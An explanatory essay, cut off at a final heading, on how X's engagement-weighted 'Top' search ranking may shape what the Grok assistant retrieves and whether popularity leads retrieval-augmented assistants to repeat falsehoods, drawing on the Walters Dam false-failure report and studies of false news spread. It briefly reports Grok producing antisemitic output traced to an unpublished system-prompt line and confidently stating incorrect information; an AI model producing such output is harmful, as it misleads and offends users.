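# Engagement ranking in language model retrieval, and how popularity comes to stand in for truth

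## How an assistant chooses what to read before it answers

Engagement ranking orders posts partly by how many people have liked, shared or replied to them. Social networks use it to decide what their users see first. Some AI assistants now search those networks before they answer a question, so the ranking also determines which posts they read. Posts become popular for many reasons besides being true, so assistants that search this way may repeat more popular falsehoods than they would if the posts were ranked differently.

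A language model learns from a large body of text, and the learning stops at some date, so the model contains nothing about this afternoon's flood. Developers address this by having the assistant look things up before it answers, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to supply a model with knowledge that its training left out. *Retrieval* is the search step, in which the assistant fetches documents or posts. The *context* is the text the model receives before it writes: the user's question, the developer's instructions and whatever the assistant has retrieved.

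The clearest social media example is Grok, xAI's assistant, which is available on the social network X. According to X, Grok decides whether to search public posts and the web before it replies.

### From the question to the answer

On 27 September 2024, as the remnants of Hurricane Helene flooded eastern Tennessee, people in Newport heard that Walters Dam, upstream on the Pigeon River, had failed. Suppose one of them had typed "Did the dam break?" into an assistant with today's search tools.

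The model first writes a query. The question as typed is hard to search with because it names no dam, place or day, so the model might turn it into "Walters Dam failure Newport". The wording of the query already biases the results, because "dam failure" and "dam holding" will bring up different posts. In older systems, a designer fixed the sequence of steps in advance. In newer systems, which Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model decides as it goes whether to search, what words to use and how many times to search. Grok works this way. *X Search*, xAI's developer documentation for its search tool, lists four functions that the model can call: searching by keyword, searching by meaning, searching for users, and fetching a whole thread.

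Next, a search system collects candidate posts. Some methods match words. This takes little computation and works well for proper names, but a search for "Walters Dam" can miss a post that uses only the dam's other name, "Waterville Dam". Other methods turn the query and every post into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and return the posts nearest to the query. Many systems run both and merge the results. The aim at this stage is to miss as little as possible, so the results also include many useless posts.

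A *ranker* then scores the candidates and puts them in order. In a textbook system, the score measures how well each passage matches the question. X's search uses a different score for "Top", its default sort, which is meant to show posts people are likely to care about. According to X's *Search Recommendations*, the system gathers about 500 posts, scores them with a formula that gives engagement the most weight, and sends on the 50 with the highest scores.

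The assistant then narrows the results to the few it will read. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) gives three to five passages as a typical number for the final context. Assistants that search X take in more because posts are short. The two examples in xAI's documentation show 19 posts fetched for one request and 44 for another, though the 44 counts a post twice if two searches returned it. Keeping the number down can save money, since xAI charges developers by the post and advises those who want to spend less to give the model less to fetch. It can also prevent errors, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of long contexts.

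The model does not receive posts that rank below the cutoff. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a pipeline that passes the top passages to the model and discards the rest. The context contains no record of the discarded posts, not even their number, so the model cannot evaluate or cite them. It can search again, but a ranker also filters the second search, and the model has little information about what the first one dropped. X's thread function partly avoids this problem by fetching a post together with its replies, so a correction that nobody liked may still reach the model along with the popular post it corrects.

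Last, the model writes the answer. If the context holds the first alarm and no correction, the likely answer in Newport is yes. If it holds both, the model has to follow one of them or report the conflict. An observer who sees only the answer cannot tell these situations apart. Tang and colleagues note that testing has the same problem in general, because a score for the final answer alone does not distinguish evidence the model ignored from evidence the search never fetched.

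### Popular, relevant, credible, true

*Engagement* means the recorded reactions to a post: likes, reposts, replies, quotes, clicks and time spent. *Popularity* is the total engagement a post has gathered, whatever the reason for it. *Relevance* is how well a document matches the question. *Credibility* is how much a source deserves to be believed, judged by its record, its expertise or its accountability for mistakes. *Truth* is whether a claim fits the facts, in this case whether the dam was standing.

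Truth, credibility, relevance and popularity are properties of different things. A claim is true or false regardless of who makes it. Credibility belongs to the source and carries over from one claim to the next. Relevance depends on both the document and the question. Popularity belongs to a post at a particular time and changes from day to day.

Everyday usage and the vocabulary of search both confuse relevance with popularity and truth. In its *Search result FAQs*, X describes top posts as the most relevant ones and says it determines relevance partly from popularity. Researchers who study medical misinformation have distinguished relevance from truth. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) explains that in this track, a shared test of search systems, assessors judged each document separately for usefulness, credibility and correctness.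 The track calls a document "harmful" if it is useful but incorrect. Usefulness there means roughly what relevance means here, and the label makes sense because a falsehood about some other topic would not mislead anyone who asked this question. Matching posts to questions more accurately will therefore not by itself keep falsehoods out.

Four cases show how far the properties can come apart. All of them could turn up in a search about a broken dam.

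| What the search finds | Popularity | Relevance | Credibility of the source | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the site posts to a dozen followers that the wall is sound | Almost none | High | High, for anyone who knows who she is | Yes |
| A video of the flooded valley, seen by millions | Very high | High | Depends on who filmed it | Yes |
| A parody account posts "Dam quits, citing pressure" | High | Low, though the keywords match | None claimed | No, if taken literally |
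| A respected newspaper reports that the dam has failed | High | High | High | No |

The engineer's post is the best evidence in the table, but a ranker that relies on engagement will drop it. Her count is low because she has few followers and posted a few minutes ago, which has almost no bearing on whether her claim is true. A ranker that relied on credibility would do better only if it could establish that she is an engineer and that she is where she says she is.

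Many popular posts are accurate, and an assistant that avoided them would lose good evidence. But a post can combine accurate footage with a false claim, and a ranker that scores posts has to give the whole post one score. After a flash flood struck the border of Nepal and China in August 2026, an account on X joined real security-camera footage of the disaster to an AI-generated clip of a fighter jet bombing a dam, and called the flood sabotage. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the first 21 seconds were fake and the remaining 26 were real. VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood; clip is AI-GENERATED* (2026) reported that the US Geological Survey attributed the flood to a collapse of glacial rock and ice.

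People who liked the joke sincerely found it funny, but their likes are not evidence about the dam. The joke can mislead when it is copied without the account name that marks it as parody, or when a program takes it literally. The clip of the jet lost its label in a similar way. Lead Stories found an earlier copy, posted on Facebook in May, with an AI watermark in the upper corner. Whoever prepared the August version had cropped the frame, which removed the watermark.

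The newspaper's mistake is the hardest of the four, and a real equivalent occurred in Newport. At 3:30 that afternoon, the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2024) told people below Walters Dam to seek higher ground at once. It said the dam had failed and named the dam operator as its source. The county mayor spoke of a "catastrophic failure". FOX Weather's *Tennessee dam suffers ‘catastrophic failure’ prompting emergency evacuations* reported the failure as fact. According to WIVK's *TEMA* (2024), the state emergency agency announced about an hour after the mayor's statement that the dam had not failed, citing its owner, Duke Energy. A Duke spokesperson later told WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station, that the company had not reported any problem with the dam's operation. When WBIR's *Cocke Co. leaders investigating false report that Walters Dam had failed* appeared, county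 leaders were still trying to find out where the false report had come from.

Everyone in that chain was a credible source, so a ranker that sorted purely by credibility at four o'clock would have put the false claim at the top, with the weather service first. (The evacuation was still sensible. The river at Newport rose at least five feet above its previous record, and officials kept the order in force after they withdrew the claim about the dam.) People also misjudge credibility. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that their human annotators had trusted many sources that a specialist site had flagged as unreliable.

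### The argument, stated as a comparison

Since every ranking will let some falsehoods through, it proves little to catch an assistant repeating one. A single screenshot can do that, and it leaves open whether the ranking had anything to do with it. The claim worth testing compares one ranking with another:

1. Some assistants pick part of their context by engagement.
2. Posts picked that way include more falsehoods than another ranking would let in.
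3. Models do not discount those falsehoods enough to cancel the difference.
4. So the answers of these assistants repeat more popular falsehoods than they otherwise would.

As an invented example, suppose a ranker keeps 50 of 500 candidate posts, and 50 of the 500 are false. If the ranking is unrelated to truth, about five of the posts it keeps will be false. If a false post is twice as likely to be kept as a true one, about nine will be false. If it is half as likely, the number falls to between two and three, and ranking by engagement protects the reader. If the model then repeats only one in five of the false posts it is shown, the four extra false posts in the twice-as-likely case add less than one false claim to the answer.

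The first premise would be false if assistants fetched posts in an order not based on engagement, or if they read every candidate post regardless of engagement. Grok's keyword search can sort by "Top" or by "Latest", which puts the newest posts first, and the model can also search by meaning. For Grok, the premise holds only if "Top" supplies a meaningful share of what the model reads.

A fair comparison, using the same questions and the same candidate posts, would refute the second premise if the posts chosen by engagement were no less accurate than those chosen another way. The premise means little unless that other way is specified. It could be newest first, relevance alone, or a scheme that weights sources by their record or claims by the agreement behind them. The result may depend on the method and on the hour. In the first hour at Newport, the newest posts would mostly have repeated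 the official alarm, so sorting by time would have gained nothing. An hour later, it would have favoured the correction, while the alarm had had much longer to collect likes. X confirms that older posts can stay at the top of its results when its algorithm rates them highly for the query.

The third premise fails if models recognize enough unreliable material that the extra falsehoods in their context don't change what the user reads. A model might identify an account as a parody, give more weight to a statement from the dam's owner than to a stranger's video, or reply that reports conflict. X warns users that Grok may "confidently provide factually incorrect information", but that warning covers its answers in general and doesn't show whether the posts caused the errors.

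The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the rest of the process stays the same. An assistant that also searches the web might find the state's *Flash Report #4 Hurricane Helene* (2024), which lists Walters Dam as not having failed, and give the right answer however X ranked its posts. The direct test is to hold the question, the candidates and the model fixed, change only the ranker, and count the false claims in the answers. That count would miss the harm done when the engineer's post falls below the cut and nothing false replaces it. The assistant may then reply that it can find no confirmed information about the dam, which is true but leaves the person in Newport no better informed.

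## How X ranks search results and what Grok gets from them

The argument's first premise is that engagement determines part of what some assistants read. This is easiest to check for Grok, because X has published the formula behind its "Top" search results and xAI has published a list of the searches Grok can run. But X does not say whether Grok's tool uses the same ranker as the public search page, and xAI does not say how often Grok sorts by "Top".

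### The "Top" formula

The 500 or so candidates for a search on X come from several places. X says that it fetches 440 posts from an index called Earlybird, and it also lists searches by meaning and searches through the network of who follows whom. The system removes posts it considers unhealthy and posts from accounts the searcher has blocked. It then scores what is left:

score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

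A separate machine-learning model produces each of the three scores. X names the ingredients but defines few of them.

| Score | Weight | What goes into it, according to X |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1 | A "social score", reactions to the post's pictures or video, scores for the author, whether the author belongs to the searcher's network, whether the post is trending |
| Health | 0.5 | Spam reports, blocks, breaches of X's rules, text that looks like spam |
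| Relevance | 0.031 | How well the post matches the query, its age, its content, the author's network, and again a "social score" |

In the engagement model, a like, reply, repost or quote has a weight of 1.0. Opening a photo has a weight of 0.5, and a "long linger", meaning staying on the post for a while, has a weight of 0.1. Someone in Newport who read a long, careful account of the dam's condition and then moved on would count a tenth as much as someone who replied "liar". X does not specify whether these weights apply to reactions the post has already had or to reactions the model predicts.

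X says that it trains the model "to optimize user engagements". After each search, X collects likes, reposts, replies and clicks and uses them in later training. Users can click only on results they see, so posts near the top are the most likely to supply that training data.

None of the three scores measures accuracy. Health comes closest, since people sometimes report or block accounts that spread falsehoods. But an accurate post can have a poor health score if many people have blocked its author, and a false one can score excellently as long as it breaks no rule and annoys nobody. Replies and quotes also count the same whether the user agrees or objects, so someone who quotes a false post to correct it may move it up the results.

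Relevance has a weight of only 0.031 in X's search ranking partly because every candidate has already matched the query in some way before the ranking starts, so the ranker is mostly choosing among posts on the right subject. The weight may also be small because X's relevance model produces large numbers, which have to be scaled down to the size of the other two scores.

### Two invented posts about the dam

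X does not publish the scales for the three scores, so this example assumes that each runs from 0 to 1. One viral post falsely reports that the dam has failed. The other post is accurate and answers the question exactly, but few people have seen it.

| | Engagement | Health | Relevance | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral false post | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.0186 | 1.32 |
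| Accurate, little-seen post | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.475 + 0.031 | 0.81 |

The false post scores about half a point higher than the accurate one. The accurate post gains 0.031 from its perfect relevance score and another 0.075 from its advantage in health. It would need an engagement score of about 0.81, instead of 0.3, to tie. Even with a health score of zero, the false post would still lead by 0.92 to 0.81, although X would probably have already filtered it out.

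The scores would be the same if the viral post were true and the little-seen post false, because no term in the formula depends on whether a post is true. The example shows that popularity can outweigh everything else in the ranking, but it doesn't show whether popular posts are false more often than others.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed scales. If relevance ran from 0 to 100 and the other two scores stayed the same, the false post would score 3.16 and the accurate one 3.88, reversing their order. The order reverses once the top of the relevance scale passes about 42. This is possible, since text-matching software commonly produces scores well above 1. X's description of "Top" is evidence against it, because X counts popularity as part of relevance. But how much engagement matters can't be determined from the weights alone, and reading "1 against 0.031" to mean that engagement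 counts 32 times as much assumes that the scales are equal.

### What Grok asks for

In its documentation, updated on 10 October 2026, xAI does not say whether Grok's keyword search sorts by "Top" or "Latest" when the model sets neither. The best evidence comes from copies of Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's question. These include a description of each tool and its settings.

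In a Grok prompt dated 17 February 2026, from a third-party collection by elifuzz, keyword search returns three "Top" posts by default and ten at most. Another third-party copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also uses "Top", with ten posts as the default. If both copies are right, the default shrank by more than two thirds in seven months, which makes the order of the results more important. Three posts are 0.6% of a pool of 500. By default, a correction ranked fifth would have reached the model in July 2025 but not in February 2026.

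Even at three posts per search, Grok can draw on more than three posts for an answer. The February prompt describes Grok as the leader of a team of agents that all have the same tools, and it allows several tool calls at once. The totals of 19 and 44 posts in xAI's examples are consistent with a system that searches more than once.

xAI does publish Grok's prompts, in a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the company now appears as SpaceXAI. In September 2026 the site listed the last change to that repository as 18 November 2025, three months before the date on elifuzz's copy, so the repository cannot confirm the later defaults. It has also been incomplete before. In July 2025 xAI blamed some of Grok's antisemitic output on a line in its system prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.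 Willison put this down to xAI updating the repository by hand.

Other evidence makes elifuzz's copy more believable. The four functions it lists for searching X have the same names in xAI's documentation eight months later, and two copies from different dates both list "Top" as the default. This doesn't show that "Top" was still the default in late 2026, since xAI has released newer models and can change a setting without announcing it.

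Engagement can also enter through filters. A post with few likes can still rank well if it has little competition, but a filter with a minimum number of likes removes every post below that number. xAI once offered such filters to developers. In May 2025 it announced Live Search, which let software built on Grok search X and the web (defenderofbasic, 2025). LangChain's *Interface XAIResponsesSearchSourceX*, the documentation of a programming library that connected to xAI's search, lists optional minimums for a post's likes and views. A developer who set the minimum number of likes to 100 would have excluded the engineer with a dozen followers, whatever she wrote.

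xAI has since retired that interface. The settings it now offers cover dates, images, video and which accounts to include or leave out, and none sets a minimum number of likes or views. But Grok can still apply such a minimum itself, because the model writes its own queries and can use X's advanced search operators. The February prompt lists operators for minimum numbers of likes, reposts and replies, and its sample query, a search for pictures of puppies or kittens, asks for posts with at least ten likes. A model that copies the sample closely would apply the same floor to a question about a dam. How often Grok does this is not public.

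xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which the company has since replaced, said that its service collected public posts from X along with engagement data: numbers of followers, views, likes, reposts, shares and replies. So xAI had the counts. The policy did not say whether the model saw them next to each post, which would matter, because a model that can see the number of likes might treat it as a reason to believe the post.

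### Searches that avoid "Top"

Grok can avoid this ranking in several ways. It can sort by "Latest", which applies no ranking and filters out only such things as spam, protected accounts and deactivated accounts. It can search by meaning, which in the February prompt has a minimum relevance score of 0.18 and no setting for likes. It can also search the open web, for which the same prompt sets a default of ten results, compared with three posts for a search of X. An older prompt in elifuzz's collection, from the Grok 4 period, included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. A model that follows such an instruction will run several kinds of search, and posts chosen by "Top" will make up only part of its context.

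This is a serious objection to any claim that engagement decides what Grok reads, but less so to the claim that engagement decides some of it. The alternatives also have problems. During a flood, people may post about a dam several times a second, so the three newest posts would all come from the last moment. For search by meaning, xAI does not explain how it orders the posts that pass the threshold, so engagement could play a part there as well.

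A second objection is that X's formula may not apply to Grok's searches. Grok's tool has the same "Top" and "Latest" labels and advanced operators as X's public search page, so xAI could plausibly be sending Grok's queries to X's existing search system. But the formula describes a search by a person with an account. X fetches candidates based on the searcher's location and interests, and takes account of whom the searcher has blocked. Neither company has said whether X uses the profile of the person asking Grok, a blank profile or a different ranker.

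The formula may also be out of date. X gives no date for it and rebuilt its main feed in January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the new feed dropped "every single hand-engineered feature" in favour of a model derived from Grok. It is unknown whether X rebuilt its search the same way. If it did, the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.031 describe an earlier system, although "Top" would presumably still favour popular posts, since X defines it that way.

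A developer outside xAI could test whether Grok's tool and X's public search page use the same ranker by running the same keyword query through both at the same moment, using a new account with no history, and comparing the posts and their order. Close agreement over a few hundred queries would suggest that they do. xAI's interface also reports the name of each function the model calls, so the developer could count how often the model searched by keyword and how often by meaning. The developer could not tell from the name whether a keyword search was sorted by "Top" or by "Latest", because one function covers both.

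### How often Grok cites X

X's ranking of posts would matter little if Grok rarely used them. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five assistants from links that users had shared publicly. Of the 14,415 Grok conversations, 8,242 (57%) included sources. The researchers counted how often each website was cited.

| Assistant | Conversations with sources | Most cited | Next |
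|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 8,242 | X: 40,624 | Wikipedia: 12,507 |
| Perplexity | 8,545 | English Wikipedia: 2,919 | Reddit: 1,642; US National Institutes of Health: 1,339 |

Grok cited X about 3.2 times as often as Wikipedia. Grok conversations that cited anything averaged nearly five links to X, though a few conversations with very long lists could have raised that average. Most of Grok's other leading sources were established news outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, spread its citations over many more sites, and Yan and colleagues do not name X among its leading sources.

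The figures show that Grok relied on X during the period the researchers covered, December 2024 to October 2025, but not how the posts reached Grok. A cited post might have come from a "Top" search, a "Latest" search, a search by meaning or a thread that the user pasted in. The comparison between X and Wikipedia also covers only two individual sites. Citations to all news sites combined could outnumber those to X, and the totals Yan and colleagues give in their discussion do not rule that out.

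The sample has its own slant because people choose which conversations to share, and they may prefer funny, flattering or alarming ones. Yan and colleagues warn about this and about the different collection periods for different assistants. Their Grok links came from grok.com, so the data leaves out Grok's public replies to users who tag it on X. Some questions also call for citations to X, such as what people are saying about a new rocket. The share of citations to X in answers to factual questions, such as whether a dam has failed, would be more useful for the argument about falsehoods.

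### The feed that produces the counts

The number of likes a post gets depends on how many people see it as well as how much they like it. Suppose two posts each get a like from 2% of the people who see them. If X shows the first to 1,000 people and the second to 100,000, the first gets 20 likes and the second gets 2,000. A search ranker that relies on likes would put the second post well above the first, although the same share of viewers liked each.

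Much of that exposure comes from X's "For You" feed, which users see by default. According to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, people write roughly 500 million posts a day, and a neural network chooses among them. X trains the network continuously on likes, reposts, replies and other interactions. The feed helps create the engagement that "Top" then counts, though it does not choose posts for Grok directly.

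X has published far more about this feed than about its search. The first release of the current code, in January 2026, named 15 actions that the model predicts but, as PPC Land noted, left out their weights. X released the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could now run the ranker themselves (quoted in Slashdot).

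*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's close reading of the August code, describes how X ranks posts. For each request, the system gathers a few thousand posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from a search for strangers' posts similar to ones the user has engaged with. For each post, the model predicts about sixty things the user might do, such as like it, reply, copy the link, follow the author, mute the author or report the post. It also estimates how many seconds the user will spend on the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. After some adjustments, it keeps 50 posts and shows about 35.

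JOPR explains that X's formula multiplies each action's weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report minus 234. Reports are rare, so their probability is tiny and would have almost no effect on the score without a large weight. The formula does not count past likes or reports, so many users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

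In an invented example, the model predicts that a user has a 6% chance of liking a calm correction about the dam and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For an alarming post, the chances are 4% and 1%. Counting only the weights for those two actions, the correction scores 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.04, and the alarming post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.07. The feed ranks the alarming post higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, although they are less likely to like it. Even a 0.02% predicted chance that the user reports the alarming post would lower its score by 0.047, to about 0.02, and put the correction first.

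The model learns these probabilities from past behaviour. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026), Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, said the model had learned to treat content that draws many likes, replies or reposts as potentially interesting to other people. Wiedemann argued that this favours anger and disinformation, but this was an expert's judgement made before X released the weights, not a measurement of the new feed. Amnesty International reached a similar view in 2025 after a technical assessment of the recommender code that X had published before the 2026 rebuild. It concluded that the system's design gave X a central role in spreading false narratives during the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom.

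Several features of the current feed work against attention piling up. When the same author has several posts in the running, each one after the first gets a lower score, to a minimum of a quarter of its original value. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose 25% of their score. The system can also lift one post per feed to around fifteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Both the engineer at the dam and someone with an equally small following who posts a false rumour would qualify for that place.

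X keeps changing the details of its ranking. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick read the code released in early December 2026 and put the weight of a like at 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. The labels appear to stop such posts from earning points for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that the change was live. Another feature, currently unused, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Such changes could reduce the reach of some viral falsehoods, but they are based on how people behave around a post and do not check its claims.

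The feed therefore makes it harder to treat likes as votes. A like tells us something about what a person who saw the post thought of it, but the total also reflects X's earlier prediction of who would react. A search that ranks by total likes counts that prediction again. The size of this effect is unclear because X does not publish what share of a typical post's likes comes from the feed, and people also reach posts through links, group chats and news coverage.

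### Engagement in other assistants

Ranking by popularity is a common default in social media search. Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets outside developers search its posts, and Meta's *Keyword Search* gives the default setting as "TOP", which returns the most popular results. A developer who connected an assistant to this search and kept the default would also build in a preference for popular posts, although this does not show that any widely used assistant relies on Threads.

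Assistants that search only the web can also be influenced by engagement, though less directly. Reddit, Perplexity's second most cited source in the data from Yan and colleagues, lets users vote posts and comments up or down and usually shows highly rated comments first. If an assistant fetches a long thread and keeps only the beginning, the votes help determine what it reads. One advantage of Reddit's votes over likes on X is that readers can lower the score of a comment they think is wrong. YouTube's recommendations bring viewers to some videos and not others, and a search engine that took account of views or links would pass some of that popularity on to the assistant.

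These routes are plausible, but the evidence for them is much thinner than for Grok. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants cited a fairly narrow set of websites repeatedly and many others only rarely. A site could be cited repeatedly because it is popular, has a good reputation or covers many subjects, and the study did not set out to separate these explanations. To find out how much votes affect what such an assistant reads, researchers would have to compare the comments it received from each Reddit thread with those it did not receive.

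## Whether false posts get more attention than true ones

If people liked and shared true and false posts equally, ranking search results by engagement would return no more falsehoods than picking posts at random. The argument's second premise therefore needs evidence that false posts get more engagement. The widespread belief that they do comes in large part from one paper about Twitter (now X).

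### Twitter rumours from 2006 to 2017

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, tried to collect every rumour on Twitter that any of six fact-checking websites had examined, starting with the network's first year. They took each site's verdict (true, false or mixed) and then looked for replies on Twitter that linked to one of the sites, because people often post such a link under a claim they doubt. They traced each reply back to the original tweet and collected all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 *cascades* involving some 3 million people. A cascade is one original post and all the reposts that descend from it. The six sites agreed on the verdicts 95 to 98% of the time.

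False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Vosoughi and colleagues also measured depth, the number of steps in the longest chain of reposts. True stories never got past ten steps, while false ones reached 19. The differences were largest for political news. False stories also spread more in news about natural disasters, the subject closest to a failed dam, but the differences were smaller.

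Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones, so a larger following doesn't explain why false stories spread more. After adjusting for such differences, a false story was still 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Removing automated accounts did not change the result.

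Vosoughi and colleagues' preferred explanation is novelty. For about 5,000 users, they sampled the tweets each person could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting a rumour, and used software to sort the text into 200 topics. False rumours differed more from these earlier tweets than true rumours did. Replies to false rumours also contained more words of surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words of sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. This evidence is suggestive, but they do not claim that novelty caused the retweets. True reports can also be novel. For example, a report that a dam has burst is more novel than a report that it is still standing, even when the dam really has burst.

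The sample is unrepresentative because fact-checkers choose what to check, and they seldom check claims that everyone accepts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, found that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organizations were "true". The true stories in the Twitter data are therefore accurate claims that sounded doubtful or had become controversial. The sample is narrower still because a cascade could enter it only if somebody had replied with a link to a fact-check.

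Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a rumour-detecting program over 3 million tweets from 2016 and had three students investigate the rumours it found that no fact-checker had covered. The students agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades, and the false ones again spread further and faster, so the fact-checkers' choices are unlikely to have produced the result. But the second sample still consists of rumours, so we can't learn much from either sample about ordinary accurate posts, such as a reading from the river gauge at Newport, which are part of what a search for the dam would return.

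### Why the difference in size matters most

Three years later, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Cascades that involve more people are usually also deeper and broader, so "farther, deeper and more broadly" might be one finding reported three times. When Juul and Ugander compared false cascades only with true cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

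The 2018 paper's main finding still stands, although people sometimes cite this comparison as a refutation. Matching on size removes any difference in size, so the comparison cannot show whether one exists. Juul and Ugander accept that the difference exists. They conclude that true and false news probably spread by much the same process and that false news is simply more infectious.

Juul's slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* explain how infectiousness can change the size of cascades without changing the shape of those of a given size. In a simple model of contagion, a four-person cascade always requires the story to be passed on three times. Infectiousness affects how likely that is, but not who passed the story to whom once it has happened, so four-person cascades look alike whether the story was catchy or dull.

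Small differences in how often people reshare a story can produce large differences in how far it spreads. As an invented example, suppose each person who shares a true story leads, on average, to 0.8 further shares, and each person who shares a false one leads to 0.9. The average cascade then involves 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 people for the true story and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 for the false one. The gap is wider among the largest cascades. If the number of further shares varies randomly around those averages, following a Poisson distribution, the false story is about five times as likely as the true one to end up with exactly 100 people, and about 31 times as likely to end up with exactly 200. A modest preference among users for sharing false stories could therefore have a large effect on what a program retrieves if it keeps only the most popular posts.

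Engagement ranking also depends on the size of a chain of reposts, not its depth. A post with 5,000 reposts gets the same credit whether they came directly from one celebrity's followers or through a dozen generations of friends. Juul and Ugander's correction therefore hardly affects the argument about retrieval, though it matters to people who study how rumours travel.

The 2018 paper also reports that a larger share of true rumours than of false ones had over 1,000 separate cascades, meaning that over 1,000 people had each posted the claim afresh instead of reposting someone else. Attention to a true claim may therefore be spread over many posts with modest counts. A ranker that scores each post separately would not combine those counts, and would rank a single false post with a very high count above them.

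An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook points the same way. Vosoughi and colleagues mention in a note that its true rumours received more shares each than its false ones. They discount this result because the sample was small and old, and because more shares do not necessarily mean deeper or faster spread. The last reason is fair given what they were studying, but the number of shares is what matters for a ranker that counts them.

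### Later studies in other places

Researchers have found versions of the same pattern elsewhere. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports that fake news on Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, passed through longer chains of people than true news. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) covers posts from Chile's mass protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. In that study, false content took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six. True content eventually grew larger because accurate posts about COVID-19 spread so widely. An assistant searching in the third hour would have found the false posts ahead, though that might have changed by the next day.

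*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examines individual retweets instead of whole cascades. With cascade size held constant, false rumours still had an advantage over true ones, which grew with distance from the original post and shrank as the rumour aged. If this holds on X today, engagement is least reliable as a sign of truth in the first hours of an emergency, when people are most likely to ask an assistant what is going on.

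The largest recent study covers ordinary news instead of rumours. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected nearly 11 million posts that linked to news sites. The posts came from seven networks, including X, Bluesky, Truth Social and LinkedIn, and most dated from January 2024. The researchers scored each of 11,520 sites for quality by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They then compared posts by the same user, which removes the effect of follower count or a talent for catchy wording.

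On all seven networks, a user's links to low-quality sites got more likes and reposts than the same user's links to high-quality ones. Links to the worst sites got only about 7% more engagement than links to the best, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues found a 70% difference in retweeting between false and true rumours. The 7% figure compares whole sites, and the 70% figure compares individual rumours. Low-quality sites publish many accurate stories and high-quality sites make some mistakes, which would shrink the difference in engagement between them.

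In the same data, high-quality news received far more engagement in total, because people posted so much more of it. In an invented example, 90 links to good sites get 100 likes each and ten links to bad sites get 107 each. The bad links do better on average, but the good ones get 9,000 likes in total and the bad ones 1,070. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that this difference between average and total engagement resolves an apparent conflict between studies that found falsehood travels further and studies that found reliable news vastly outweighs unreliable news.

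Neither figure directly measures what a search would select. The 7% applies to posts by the same person, but a ranker compares posts by different people. A wire service with millions of followers may get more likes for a dull, accurate report than a stranger gets for an exciting lie, and X's "Top" formula also factors in the author. Mosleh and colleagues say their method can't settle comparisons between users. The total for high-quality news doesn't help much either, because a search returns individual posts for one query. If few good outlets have published anything on a question, the overall abundance of good journalism won't keep false posts out of the results.

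The preference for low-quality links was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so a ranking algorithm can't be the whole explanation. On X, low-quality links also got more views, but the relationship between quality and views was only about a fifth as strong as the relationship between quality and likes and reposts. Mosleh and colleagues think that users' own tastes may account for most of the pattern. They add that much of it comes from weak engagement with a few famous newspapers, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, more than from unusual success among low-quality sites.

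### Outrage, and what engagement ranking selects

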